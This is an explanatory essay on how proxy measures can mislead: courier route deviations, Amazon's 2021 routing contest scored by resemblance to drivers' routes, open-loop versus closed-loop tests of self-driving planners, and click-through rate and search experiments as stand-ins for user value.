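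Li and Phillips found that drivers were more likely to deviate and to lengthen the route when they had more customers to visit. They suggested that the company concentrate on those routes. But extra distance is weak evidence that the drivers were wrong. If the planner has found the shortest route, no other order can be shorter, so even a deviation that delivered every parcel sooner would probably look bad when judged by distance.

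Customers' ZIP codes were very useful for predicting where drivers would deviate. Local conditions such as parking or opening hours could explain this, but so could the habits of the crews who worked in those areas.

Deviation is common elsewhere. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) found that Amazon's drivers systematically depart from the quickest tours. Yu (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Couriers' Routing Behaviors*, found that meal couriers often deviated from the suggested path, but most stayed close to it.

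### The Shanghai couriers

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, tried to estimate how much time couriers lose by deviating from the quickest route. They used six months of records from Cainiao, a large Chinese logistics company, covering 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. They trained a model to predict the time between any two stops, then used its predictions to solve the travelling salesman problem (TSP). At each point on a route, they compared the courier's next stop with the one on the quickest remaining route.

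The couriers chose the computed next stop 47% of the time. The share was 65% when two parcels remained, but below 30% when 14 or more remained. Distance had the strongest influence on their choices, and each 1% of extra distance made them about 1.3% less likely to pick a stop. They favoured stops on the computed route, but a stop lost that advantage if it was about 37% further away than the alternative in both distance and time.

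The researchers then compared the predicted time of each route a courier drove with that of the computed route. The driven routes' predicted times were 91% longer on average, but a few extreme cases pulled the average up, so the median of 54% better describes a typical route. The median was 29% for shorter routes and 80% for longer ones. Only about 6% of the driven routes matched or beat the predicted time of the computed route.

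These figures need some caution, because Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul computed the optimum themselves and did not know what guidance the couriers had. A courier whose app suggested a different order would count as deviating even if they followed it exactly. The researchers also had no information about the parcels or customers that might explain a courier's choice, so someone who hurried across the district with an urgent parcel would look inefficient.

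The analysis covered 54,390 routes with between 3 and 19 stops, because longer ones took too long to solve exactly. The results may not carry over to a van with 120 stops. "Travel time" also included handing over the parcel, which is why the median predicted speed was 2.85 kilometres per hour, slower than most people walk. A better stop order can shorten only the driving part of that time.

The comparison probably also makes the computed routes look better than they are. The software searches for the lowest predicted total, so it tends to select drives whose times the model has underestimated. For the same reason, a headline with a lucky click-through rate tends to do worse later. Couriers' own routes took a median of 51% longer than predicted, and the computed routes would probably have overrun too. Nobody tested the computed routes on the road, so the study cannot establish how much time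 the couriers would have saved.

### Local knowledge or short-sightedness

Dieter and colleagues give two possible reasons why drivers deviate from the planned route. Drivers may know things about traffic, parking and customers that the planner's data omit, in which case their routes could work better than the plan. Or they may follow personal preferences that make the route worse. Both probably happen, and records of the driven routes mix the two.

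Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul lean towards short-sightedness as the explanation. They think couriers like quick gains and give too little weight to the rest of the route, like the driver in the three-customer example who goes to B too early. If the couriers had been avoiding traffic that was missing from the model, their routes should have taken less time than predicted, but they usually took more. The researchers also found no correlation between how far a route departed from the optimum and how much it overran.

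This counts against the idea that couriers have much better information about traffic. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they know more about parking or which customers are out, because these can delay a courier on any route. A courier might choose an order of stops that avoids the worst of these delays and still take longer than predicted. Couriers' preference for nearby stops grew stronger during the evening rush hour, which could be sensible caution about getting stuck on a long drive.

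Experience seems to prevent some very bad routes without changing the typical one much. For couriers who had worked 11 days or fewer, routes were predicted to take 125% longer on average than the computed ones, compared with 83% for more experienced couriers. But the medians were almost identical, at 55% and 54%.

Dieter and colleagues suggest that a pattern shared by many drivers is more likely to reflect knowledge, because personal preferences differ between drivers. The Shanghai results give a reason to doubt this, since couriers there commonly preferred nearby stops, and a common habit can still waste time.

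Researchers would need to know the plan each driver received, the order in which they made the stops and their reasons for departing from the plan to separate the explanations. They would also need separate times for driving, parking, walking and handover, and a record of which deliveries succeeded at the first attempt. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) provides some of this for a logistics company that operates in two countries. It includes the planned and driven stop orders, arrival information and the time windows in which deliveries are due. Researchers could use these to check whether drivers who departed from the plan were more often on time. The distances are straight lines, though, so they do not reflect one-way streets or detours.

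A company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning each driver to follow the plan on some days and choose their own routes on others, then comparing finishing times, successful deliveries and accidents. If drivers have useful knowledge that the plan leaves out, they should do better on the days they choose their own routes. The answer might differ between areas, and drivers would need time to get used to the planned routes before the comparison was fair.

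DPD Ireland did something similar, but without random assignment. Its experienced drivers insisted they could plan better routes than the software, so managers asked them to follow its routes for three or four weeks. According to the managers, the drivers then saw the benefits, and the company typically took three or four vans off the road at each depot, saving about €1,000 a week per van. This suggests that the drivers had overestimated their own routes. But the company also improved its address data and loading system, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the saving came from the stop order.

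The company also departed from the shortest plan by letting drivers work in areas they broadly knew, allowing for stops of different lengths and trying to finish each route near the driver's home. The managers say the result is slightly less efficient on paper but that everybody uses it.

### Building couriers' habits into the plan

Deutsche Post, the German postal company, also changed its planner to suit its couriers. *Human-Centric Parcel Delivery at Deutsche Post with Operations Research and Machine Learning* (Arıkan, Kranz and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that searches past tours for precedence constraints, which are rules that one stop must come before another.

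Suppose a courier has delivered to a bakery before the school next door on 48 of the last 50 days. The algorithm could make that order a rule without any data on the reason, which might be the bakery's closing time or the crowd of parents outside the school. It then searches for an efficient tour that follows all its selected rules. This way, no one has to write down everything couriers know, which Arikan and Witt consider almost impossible.

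Deutsche Post uses the system to plan daily routes in about 13,000 districts and to provide live tracking and estimated delivery times for 1.6 million parcels a day. Arıkan and colleagues say the customised routes are a main reason the estimates are accurate. The company needs to know roughly which stops come first to predict when a van will reach a customer, so a slightly longer plan that the courier follows may serve customers better than a shorter one left unused.

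Sal (2020), in *Challenges Solutions in Deploying OR Projects*, reports that pilots significantly increased "tour loyalty", or how closely couriers followed the plan. This helps predict arrival times, but it does not show that the tours became faster. A planner could achieve high loyalty by repeating a courier's old route, including any habit of going to the nearest stop too early.

### When the work does not fit the day

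A plan that underestimates the work can put pressure on drivers if the company uses it to set a quota. Suppose the company allows one minute per stop for parking and walking in Plan X. The company then expects the driver to finish in 180 + 120 = 300 minutes, but the work takes 360. To make up the hour by driving faster, the driver would have to do three hours of driving in two. Otherwise, the driver would have to skip breaks, rush with heavy boxes or leave some parcels undelivered.

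Suzuki and Lan, in *Driver-Centric Vehicle Routing for Parcel Delivery*, describe drivers whose work quotas leave so little time for restroom visits that they often have to urinate into bottles in the back of their trucks. They propose a planner that gives drivers regular chances to use a public restroom or one at a business customer. The planned time for such a route may be longer, but drivers need those breaks.

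Their work is about comfort and does not establish that quotas cause injuries. To test that, researchers would need injury and crash records, along with each driver's hours, stops and quota. They would also have to account for the extra driving and lifting that come with more stops. Comparing injuries and crashes before and after a company changed its quotas, and against similar depots where nothing changed, would be more convincing than a correlation.

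*Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2025) provides better evidence that drivers respond to delivery rules by falsifying records. The study covered 852 drivers at a large Indian delivery company over six months in 2019. The drivers could choose their own stop order, but the company expected them to attempt every parcel every day, however long it took. One driver said he usually worked 10 or 11 hours and had no time to rest.

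Drivers could mark a parcel "not attempted", but they rarely did because they risked a reprimand. Managers questioned them about failed deliveries in front of their co-workers. A driver who entered "customer unavailable" without visiting the address might escape blame. The driver could also try again the next day, because the company allowed three attempts before returning a parcel to the seller.

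The company identified these fake remarks using the driver's location and calls to the customer. Arora and colleagues report that 98.3% of drivers entered at least one during the study. Drivers entered an average of 2.7 a day among 63 parcels, or about 4%. The paper also gives an overall share of 1.77%, which does not fit that average. Pay is unlikely to be the main cause, because the drivers received a fixed salary and only a small bonus for successful deliveries. One driver's bonus for the month was 184 rupees, or about $2.27.

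The researchers estimate that fake remarks reduced the next day's successful deliveries by 1.6% and successful first attempts by 1.86%. They think drivers prioritized the parcels they had lied about, to hide the lie, and had less time for new ones. To separate this effect from other causes of a bad day, they used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on a factor that affects the next day's deliveries only by changing the number of fake remarks. If that factor affects deliveries in any other way, the estimate could be wrong.

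The study shows that a company can require drivers to attempt every parcel and still get records of attempts that never happened. If the company later used those records to learn when customers are at home, some of its data would come from visits that nobody made. The study does not show that a poor route plan led to the fake remarks, because these drivers chose their own routes.

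## Scoring a route or a drive by its match with human drivers

Deutsche Post took rules from its couriers' past routes, but its planner still searched for an efficient tour. In 2021, Amazon ran a contest for software that puts a day's deliveries in order. Amazon left efficiency out of the score and gave the prize to the team whose routes came closest to those that drivers had driven.

Winkenbach and Merchán (2021), in *Informational Pre-Kick-Off Webinar*, told entrants that a route's theoretical length, duration or cost does not fully define its quality. They hoped software could learn experienced drivers' local knowledge by learning to reproduce the order in which those drivers visit their stops.

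### The data and the task

Entrants in Amazon's 2021 routing challenge received a main file of 6,112 routes that the company's drivers had completed in 2018 in and around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022, *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*). The average route had 148 stops and 239 parcels and took 8.1 hours, with 3.6 hours spent travelling between stops and 4.5 hours serving them.

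For each route, entrants could see the driver's order of stops, the estimated travel time between every pair of stops, the size of the parcels and any delivery windows. They could also see Amazon's quality grade for the route, which was high for 2,718 routes, medium for 3,292 and low for only 102. According to MIT News, 229 teams formed to compete for prizes worth $175,000, and the organisers received 45 final submissions. The organisers ran each submission on another 3,072 routes, all graded high, without revealing the drivers' order.

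### How the score works

The score compares the driver's order, A, with the software's order, B. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, give the formula as

score = SD × ERPₙₒᵣₘ / ERPₑ

A lower score is better, and an exact match gets zero.

SD stands for sequence deviation, which depends only on the order of the stops. If cᵢ is the position in the driver's route of the software's i-th stop, and n is the number of stops, then

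SD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (|cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁| − 1)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. Suppose the driver visited A, B, C, D and E, and the software proposes A, C, B, D, E. The proposed stops have positions 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 in the driver's route, so the jumps between them are 2, 1, 2 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each leaves a total of 2, and SD is 2/20 × 2 = 0.2.

By this formula, the reverse order, E, D, C, B, A, also gets an SD of zero because every stop still has the same neighbours, although the organisers' slides describe zero as a sign of identical sequences. SD therefore measures whether neighbouring stops stay together and is hardly affected by the direction of travel. Reversing the route could move the delivery to the customer at A from morning to evening.

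ERP, or edit distance with real penalty, adds up a penalty for each insertion, deletion and substitution needed to turn the software's order into the driver's. The penalty is larger when the stops involved are further apart, so confusing two houses on the same street adds a much smaller penalty than confusing two at opposite ends of a town. The slides weight each edit by physical distance, while later papers use normalised travel time. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) explains that dividing the total penalty, ERPₙₒᵣₘ, by the number of edits, ERPₑ, gives the average penalty per edit.

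Direction can affect this average even when the proposed route is imperfect. An entry described in *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) sometimes produced routes in the wrong direction. Choosing the better direction every time would have cut its average score by about a quarter.

### Closer matches took longer to drive

*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2022), the winning team's paper, uses as a test set the 1,107 training routes that Amazon had graded high and on which the driver had delivered every parcel. The team computed the quickest possible tour for each route and compared it with the driver's. The University of Waterloo's web page about the team's method, *Amazon Zone Sticker*, adds a figure for tours that follow the driver's order of zones, the small areas into which Amazon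 divides each route.

| Route | Average travel time | Extra time over the quickest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest possible | 10,853 seconds | – | 0.070 |
| Quickest that finishes one zone at a time | 11,235 seconds | 3.5% | 0.049 |
| Quickest that also follows the driver's zone order | 11,725 seconds | 8.0% | 0.005 |
| Driver's own | 12,250 seconds | 12.9% | 0 |

Each step towards the driver's route improves the score and adds travel time. The drivers spent about 23 minutes longer travelling than the quickest tours would have taken. A company that treated the score as a measure of efficiency would rank these four sets of routes in reverse, with the slowest as the most efficient.

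Drivers may not have wasted the 23 minutes in the table. As with the Shanghai couriers, the quickest tours are based on estimated travel times, and nobody drove them. A driver could also make up the time by saving about 10 seconds at each stop, and neither travel time nor the score would show whether that happened.

The two measures partly agree. Random tours scored 0.915, so the quickest tours were much closer to the drivers' tours than random ones were. Most of what a driver does is consistent with wanting to avoid long drives, and the contest was about the rest of the driver's behavior.

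Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, argue that a planner should consider both travel time and resemblance to the driver's route. On one of Amazon's routes, their software found a tour of 172 minutes where the driver had taken 177, and another of 174.5 minutes that resembled the driver's route more closely than the quickest tour did. They propose giving the company a range of such compromises, so that it can see how much time a closer resemblance adds and decide whether to accept it.

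### Whose pattern did the software learn?

Most of the improvement in the table comes from zones. A route had about 20 zones, with about seven stops in each. On a typical route, at least 19 of the 147 drives between customers have to cross from one zone to another, so at most about 87% can stay within a zone. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues found that consecutive stops shared a zone around 85% of the time, which is close to that limit.

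Amazon created the zones. Photographs collected on the University of Waterloo page show zone codes on parcel stickers and on the sheets that drivers receive at the depot. The sheets pair each code with a coloured, numbered bag, which probably holds the parcels for that zone. A driver who finishes one zone before starting the next can empty a bag, fold it up and move it out of the way. In one example, the quickest tour leaves a zone for a single stop and then comes back, which saves driving but would mean opening a second bag before finishing the first.

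This is a good reason for the drivers' longer routes, and a travel-time matrix omits it. But it has little to do with parking, traffic or which customers are at home. A new driver with no local knowledge could follow the same pattern by working through the list.

The winning method exploited this pattern. Zones have codes such as A-2.1E, and Cook and colleagues noticed that drivers tended to visit zones in runs, such as D-zones 1, 2 and 3 followed by C-zones 3, 2 and 1. Keeping each zone's stops together gave a score of 0.049. Borrowing the order of zones from a similar past route reduced it to about 0.033, and adding rules based on the codes reduced it to 0.020. The submitted version scored 0.0248 on the organisers' hidden routes, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.0353.

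Teams further down the table seem to have learned little beyond keeping each zone together. *Just Passing Through*, by Cook, Held and Helsgaun, gives scores of 0.0484 for the fifth-placed team and 0.0504 for the ninth. Minimising travel time while keeping each zone together scored 0.0487, though on different routes.

*Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* reports a score of 0.0206 for routes that kept the driver's exact zone order but shuffled the stops within each zone. That is better than the winning score, although again on different routes. A driver who followed such a route would go back and forth along the same few streets, visiting seven houses in random order. This barely affects the score, because the houses are close together and each mistake adds only a small penalty.

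They concluded that the main challenge was to recover how Amazon planned its routes. Amazon gave drivers a computed tour, which the drivers could change, and did not release those tours to entrants. Suppose a driver kept 90 of 100 planned links between stops and changed the other 10 for good local reasons. Software that reproduced the original plan would match 90 of the driver's links but contain none of the driver's knowledge.

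Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell how much their method recovers drivers' behaviour and how much it recovers Amazon's planning process, and that they would need the planned tours to find out. With these, researchers could score software only on the links that drivers changed. Konovalenko and Iversen's deviations dataset includes both the planned and the driven orders for another company, so it allows this kind of test.

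Researchers still use Amazon's score. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues reached 0.0302, which would have come second in the contest. In 2026, *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* presented a model that learned which groupings of zone codes drivers tended to follow, and a penalty for travelling between each pair of zones. This lowered the score from 0.0633 for a plan based on distance alone to 0.0533. Without the groupings, the software's routes crossed between the larger groups at least 24% more often than the drivers' did. The model gives a readable description of the routes, but it is still unclear who created the pattern.

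### Missed delivery windows

About 8% of the parcels on an average route had a delivery window. Cook and colleagues checked the order of stops on their 1,107 test routes against these windows and found that the drivers' routes missed 647 of them. Tours planned without considering the windows missed between 667 and 695, only slightly more than the drivers' routes.

These misses are calculated from estimated driving and service times, so some drivers may have arrived on time in practice. They are also rare, at about 0.4% of all stops. But the team could easily have avoided them. When they added the time windows to the version that kept zones together, the misses fell to zero and the score hardly changed.

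Adding the time windows to their best model, however, worsened its score from 0.01993 to 0.02148, or about 8%. The extra constraints may have made it harder to find a good tour within the one-second limit. A simpler possible explanation is that matching a driver exactly requires copying the driver's late deliveries, so any correction counts as an error. The same would happen to a model scored on its agreement with a bank's past decisions if it approved loans the bank had mistakenly refused.

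Cook and colleagues left the time windows out of their final model. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also ignored them, along with van and parcel sizes, because they had little effect on the score. These decisions made sense for winning the contest, but a company using the software would presumably want to add the windows back, and would have to accept a worse score.

### What a high grade means

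The case for matching drivers would be stronger if their routes were known to be good. Amazon tried to ensure this by testing software only against highly graded routes. Merchán and colleagues say the grades came from an analysis of route quality, delivery defects and other factors broadly related to driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) says planning experts assigned the grades. Both accounts could be true, but neither gives a formula or the weight of each factor.

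*Generating Practical Last-Mile Delivery Routes Using a Data-Informed Insertion Heuristic* finds that the grade had a statistically significant relationship not only with travel time but also with sharp turns, backtracking and the time at which drivers visited each neighbourhood. So the grade seems to contain information that route length misses. It is hard to tell whether this information is enough, since nobody outside Amazon can check the grade against complaints, injuries or late parcels.

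Even a perfect grade would apply only to the route the driver drove. The software's proposal is scored only by its distance from that one good route. There may be several good ways to deliver 148 stops, and a planner that found a better one than the driver would score worse than a planner that copied the driver exactly. The grade could be more useful if Amazon trained a model to predict it for new routes, which is roughly what the insertion-heuristic study does. But the prediction would be another proxy, and optimising it could push routes into unfamiliar conditions.

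An advantage of agreement is that drivers may be more willing to follow a familiar route, which the companies in the previous section valued. But the contest measured how closely the software's routes resembled old ones, and no driver received a new route. Amazon would have to give drivers the winning software's routes to find out whether they would follow them.

### Self-driving: open-loop and closed-loop tests

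Developers of self-driving cars can let the software drive and see what happens, usually in a simulator first. They call this a closed-loop test, because each decision affects what the software faces next. In an open-loop test, the software receives a moment from a recorded human drive and plans the next few seconds. Developers then measure how far the plan is from the path the human took, often using the average displacement error:

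(1/T) Σ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

Here pₜ is the planned position at moment t, hₜ is the human's position, and T is the number of moments compared. The test then moves to another recorded moment, regardless of what the software planned.

Suppose the software steers slightly to the right, so that the car drifts 10 centimetres every second. In a three-second open-loop test, its plan is off by 10, 20 and 30 centimetres after one, two and three seconds, an average error of 20 centimetres. The next test starts from the human's position again, so the error never gets larger. In a closed-loop test, if the software didn't correct the drift, the car would be 3 metres off course after 30 seconds, almost the width of a lane.

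The software may be bad at correcting a drift from the human's path, because human drivers rarely stray that far and the training data contain few examples of how to recover. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a system that learns by imitation makes a mistake with probability ε at each step along the human's path, its expected total penalty over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², not εT as one might expect. Doubling the length of the drive can then quadruple the penalty.

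Displacement error also treats all directions alike. A plan that passes half a metre closer to an empty pavement than the human driver did has the same error as one that passes half a metre closer to a cyclist. And if the human overtook a parked van where the software would have waited behind it, the software gets a large error even though waiting may have been just as safe.

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Felipe Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models to steer from camera images, then compared each model's prediction error on stored data with how well it drove in a simulated town. Prediction error did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. The correlation was stronger with a more suitable error measure and with stored data that included views from side cameras, which resemble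 what a car sees when it has strayed from its path.

Daniel Dauner and colleagues found a sharper conflict in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They used nuPlan, a benchmark that scores planners out of 100 on both kinds of test. A planner built from simple driving rules scored 92 in closed-loop tests with reacting traffic but 42 in open-loop tests. A learned planner given the centre line of its lane and its own recent motion, but no information about other vehicles, scored 54 in the closed-loop tests and 86 in the open-loop tests.

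Their combined planner won the 2023 nuPlan contest. It used the rules for the first two seconds of each plan and a learned correction for the rest. In closed-loop driving, the car replans before it reaches the corrected part, so the correction could raise the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. Replaying the human's recorded path gives a perfect open-loop match, but it scored only 80 when the surrounding traffic reacted, because the replayed path doesn't adjust when other cars move differently than they did in the recording.

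On nuScenes, another open-loop benchmark, Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network with no camera images could compete with full driving systems on displacement error, using little more than the car's recent motion. Zhiqi Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that nearly three-quarters of the nuScenes driving was straight ahead. On a straight road, continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the human did, so a system can match the human driver there without camera images.

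### Newer driving benchmarks

Researchers responded by changing both kinds of test. NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, still starts from recorded scenes, but it plays the software's plan forward for four seconds while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. It then scores the plan on collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road, so a safe plan does not get a worse score simply because the human driver chose another. Dauner and colleagues found that these scores agreed with closed-loop results better than displacement error did.

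Bench2Drive, also from 2024, tests complete driving systems in closed loop on 220 short simulated routes. One system, UniAD, planned paths averaging about 0.7 metres from the reference driver's, compared with 1.7 metres for another system, TCP. But TCP had the better driving score, at about 60 to UniAD's 46, so ranking the two by displacement error would have picked the system that drove worse. This doesn't show that the closer match made UniAD drive worse, because the systems also differ in training and design.

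Closed-loop tests take more computing and need a simulator that produces realistic camera images. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wei Cao and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefits with less computing. They start with real recordings and create artificial camera views for nearby positions, headings and speeds. The driving software makes a plan from each view, and the test gives the most weight to the views closest to where the software's earlier plan would have taken the car. A system that can't recover from a small drift should do badly on this test.

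This method's scores predicted closed-loop scores with an R² of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the best existing open-loop method. R² is the share of the variation in closed-loop scores between planners that the test accounts for. A test on stored data can therefore be a fairly good proxy if it estimates what would happen next, though the remaining variation is enough to put two similar planners in the wrong order. The closed-loop scores also come from simulated driving, where the other cars follow simpler rules than people do, so a high R² doesn't establish that the test predicts crashes on real roads.

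## Click-through rate: what a click shows and what it misses

Websites seldom have an expert's choices to copy, as Amazon had its drivers' routes, but they do have records of what visitors clicked. The click-through rate (CTR), the share of showings that led to a click, relates to an outcome V, such as a visitor reading an article to the end, as follows:

P(V) = CTR × P(V | click) + (1 − CTR) × P(V | no click)

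P(V | click) is the chance of the outcome among people who clicked, and P(V | no click) is the chance among people who didn't. A site that measures only CTR has only one of the three quantities on the right.

Here is an invented example, in which a news site tries two headlines for the same article:

| | Teasing headline | Plain headline |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CTR | 8% | 5% |
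| Clicks | 800 | 500 |
| Share of clickers who finish the article | 25% | 60% |
| People who finish the article | 200 | 300 |

Nobody can finish the article without opening it, so the last term of the formula is zero. The teasing headline gets 1.6 times as many clicks, but people who click on the plain one are 2.4 times as likely to finish. If the site picks the headline with the higher CTR, a third fewer people will read the article to the end.

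Other outcomes don't require a click. If the plain headline is "Mill Park closed until June", people can learn what they need to know without opening the article, but CTR counts all 9,500 people who didn't click as failures. Similarly, someone might see an online advertisement for boots, not click on it, and buy the boots in a shop on Saturday.

### Misleading titles and prominent positions

Many sites use a model to predict how likely a visitor is to click on each article, then put the articles with the highest predictions at the top. The model learns from past clicks. But people click before they have seen the article, so the click is recorded the same way whether they read every word or leave after three seconds. If titles that promised a shocking secret got many clicks in the past, the model will favour new titles with similar wording, even if the articles contain no secret.

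Writers can see which titles reach the top and may start writing more like them. CTR was already a poor proxy because it counted disappointed clickers as successes, and the writers' response makes it a worse one.

Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, suspect that years of choosing banner ads by their clicks are the reason some of them flash or promise a prize, sometimes at the expense of the brand's message. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments did not test it.

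An item's position on the page also affects its CTR. A simple model separates the two influences:

P(click) = P(visitor looks at that position) × P(click | visitor looks)

Suppose 80% of visitors look at the top story and 20% look at the fifth. Story X is at the top, and 10% of the people who look at it click, so its CTR is 8%. Story Y is fifth, and 20% of the people who look at it click, so its CTR is 4%. Y has half the CTR of X even though people who look at it are twice as likely to click.

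A model that learns from the raw rates will keep X at the top, where it will continue to collect more clicks. The site could find out that Y is better by swapping the two stories for a small random group of visitors. The swap would also let the site estimate how much attention each position gets and correct the rates of other stories for it.

### People who click and people who buy

Advertisers commonly want purchases, but these are rare, so they often use clicks as a proxy. Dalessandro and his colleagues tested this proxy in 58 campaigns from 2011. In each campaign, an advertising firm showed banner ads to about 5,000 randomly selected web browsers a day for one to five months. The researchers recorded whether each browser's user clicked the ad, visited chosen pages on the brand's website, or bought something within a set period, typically seven days.

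For each campaign, one model was trained to predict clicks, another site visits and a third purchases. All three were then tested on how well they predicted purchases. If people who click resemble people who buy, the model trained on clicks should also predict purchases well.

Models trained on clicks were no better than guessing at telling buyers from non-buyers. Their average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer, was 0.49, while guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on purchases averaged 0.53, and models trained on site visits did significantly better than either.

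They also looked at how many buyers each model placed in the top 20% of its list. For a campaign with 100 buyers, their average results would work out roughly as follows:

| How the advertiser chooses people | Buyers among the top 20% |
|---|---|
| At random | 20 |
| Model trained on clicks | 18 |
| Model trained on purchases | 24 |
| Model trained on site visits | 32 |

Site visits predicted purchases better than past purchases did, probably because almost half the campaigns had fewer than one purchase per million showings. A model that learns from ten buyers may mostly learn peculiarities of those ten people. Site visits are much more common, and visitors seem to resemble buyers closely enough that the extra data outweighs the differences between them. In the few campaigns with many purchases, neither kind of model was clearly better.

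The campaigns covered many industries, but they all came from one firm that sold ad targeting, and all four researchers had ties to its research group. The study also left out products sold only offline.

Finding likely buyers is not the same as finding people whom an ad will persuade. For a person with characteristics x, the effect of the ad is

P(purchase | x, ad) − P(purchase | x, no ad)

Suppose that 5% of a shop's regular customers buy after seeing its ad, but 4.9% would have bought anyway. The ad then adds only 0.1 percentage points. Clicks can't help estimate how many people would buy without the ad, because people can't click on an ad they haven't seen. Site visits can, in principle, because people visit a brand's website with or without an ad. Dalessandro and colleagues report that further, less rigorous experiments supported this use of site visits.

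### A bug that raised revenue

People may click on a search advertisement because the ordinary results are bad. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%.

People searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads, which had become more useful relative to the results around them. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. If the company had judged experiments by these short-term gains, it would have had a reason to make its search engine worse.

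The paper compares the extra revenue to what a shop earns by raising its prices, which works until customers go elsewhere. To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

A session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. An experiment can't measure success by the number of users, because the researchers decide how many are in each group. Searches per session are hard to interpret, since people may search more because they are struggling or less because they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged its experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

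Suppose a normal user has 10 sessions a month with 2 searches in each, for a total of 20. A bug might reduce sessions to 9 but raise searches per session to 2.5, for a total of 22.5. Total searches have risen by 12.5%, but the user is coming back 10% less often.

Another experiment, at Bing, shows that even the number of clicks can be wrong. Engineers added code that made the site slightly slower after each click on a result, yet users seemed to click more. Websites often record a click by having the browser request a tiny image, and the request can fail if the browser moves to the next page too soon. The delay probably gave more of these requests time to get through, so Bing recorded more clicks even though people weren't clicking more.

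### How today's ads affect later clicks

An ad that gets clicks today can make people less willing to click on ads in future. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied this on Google's search pages in *Focus on the Long-Term*. They call a fall in people's inclination to click on ads "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

Suppose a search engine adds more ads and its revenue immediately rises by 10%. Over the next three months, its users become 15% less likely to click on any ad. Revenue is then 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times its original level, a fall of 6.5%. A one-week A/B test would have measured only the 10% gain.

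Simply running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the immediate effect of the extra ads changes with the seasons and with other system updates. These changes can easily hide a gradual shift in users' habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways around this.

One method is to end the test by giving both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in their clicks must come from what they saw before. This works well, but the researchers have to wait until the end of a test that may last several months.

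The other method gives results while the test is still running. One group of users gets the new version throughout the test. Each day, the researchers also choose a new group at random from users who normally see the old version, and show them the new one for that day only. Both groups see the same ads on any given day, but only the first group is used to them. If the first group clicks less, the likely reason is its earlier experience with the new version.

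The Google researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' inclination to click moved gradually towards a new level. The main cause was the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked on, judged by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years.

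According to Hohnhold and colleagues, the cut was good for both users and the business. They worked in Google's search ads group, so this is the company's own judgement. They had few studies to learn from because each took about three months. They also found it much harder to predict the effects of changing an ad's appearance than the effects of changing its quality.

### Later experiments on ads

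Later experiments support the idea that short tests can mislead, but they don't show that fewer ads are always better. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora. Listeners who got more audio ads spent fewer hours on the service, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested. The paper also summarises a search-engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang (2020), in which people who saw 17% fewer ads were less satisfied than the comparison group.

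Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied a random group of Facebook users, 0.5% of the total, whom the company had shown almost no ads since they joined, and compared them with users who saw ads. The researchers offered 53,166 users across the two groups different amounts of money to stop using Facebook for a month. The median user wanted $31.04 in the group with ads and $31.95 in the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, users with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site.

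Several of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. They also surveyed only people who had used the site in the past month. If ads had driven some people away, the survey would have left them out, and the remaining users might care less about ads than average.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, varied the number of ads separately from their quality. They had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. The extension hid 82% of the ads for some users and, for others, replaced their ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each group had its own control group.

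Hiding the ads increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%, and the effect remained small over 19 weeks. Replacing the ads reduced ad clicks by 0.25 standard deviations and, in the long run, time on the site by 13%. Neither change affected how much money people wanted in exchange for giving up Facebook.

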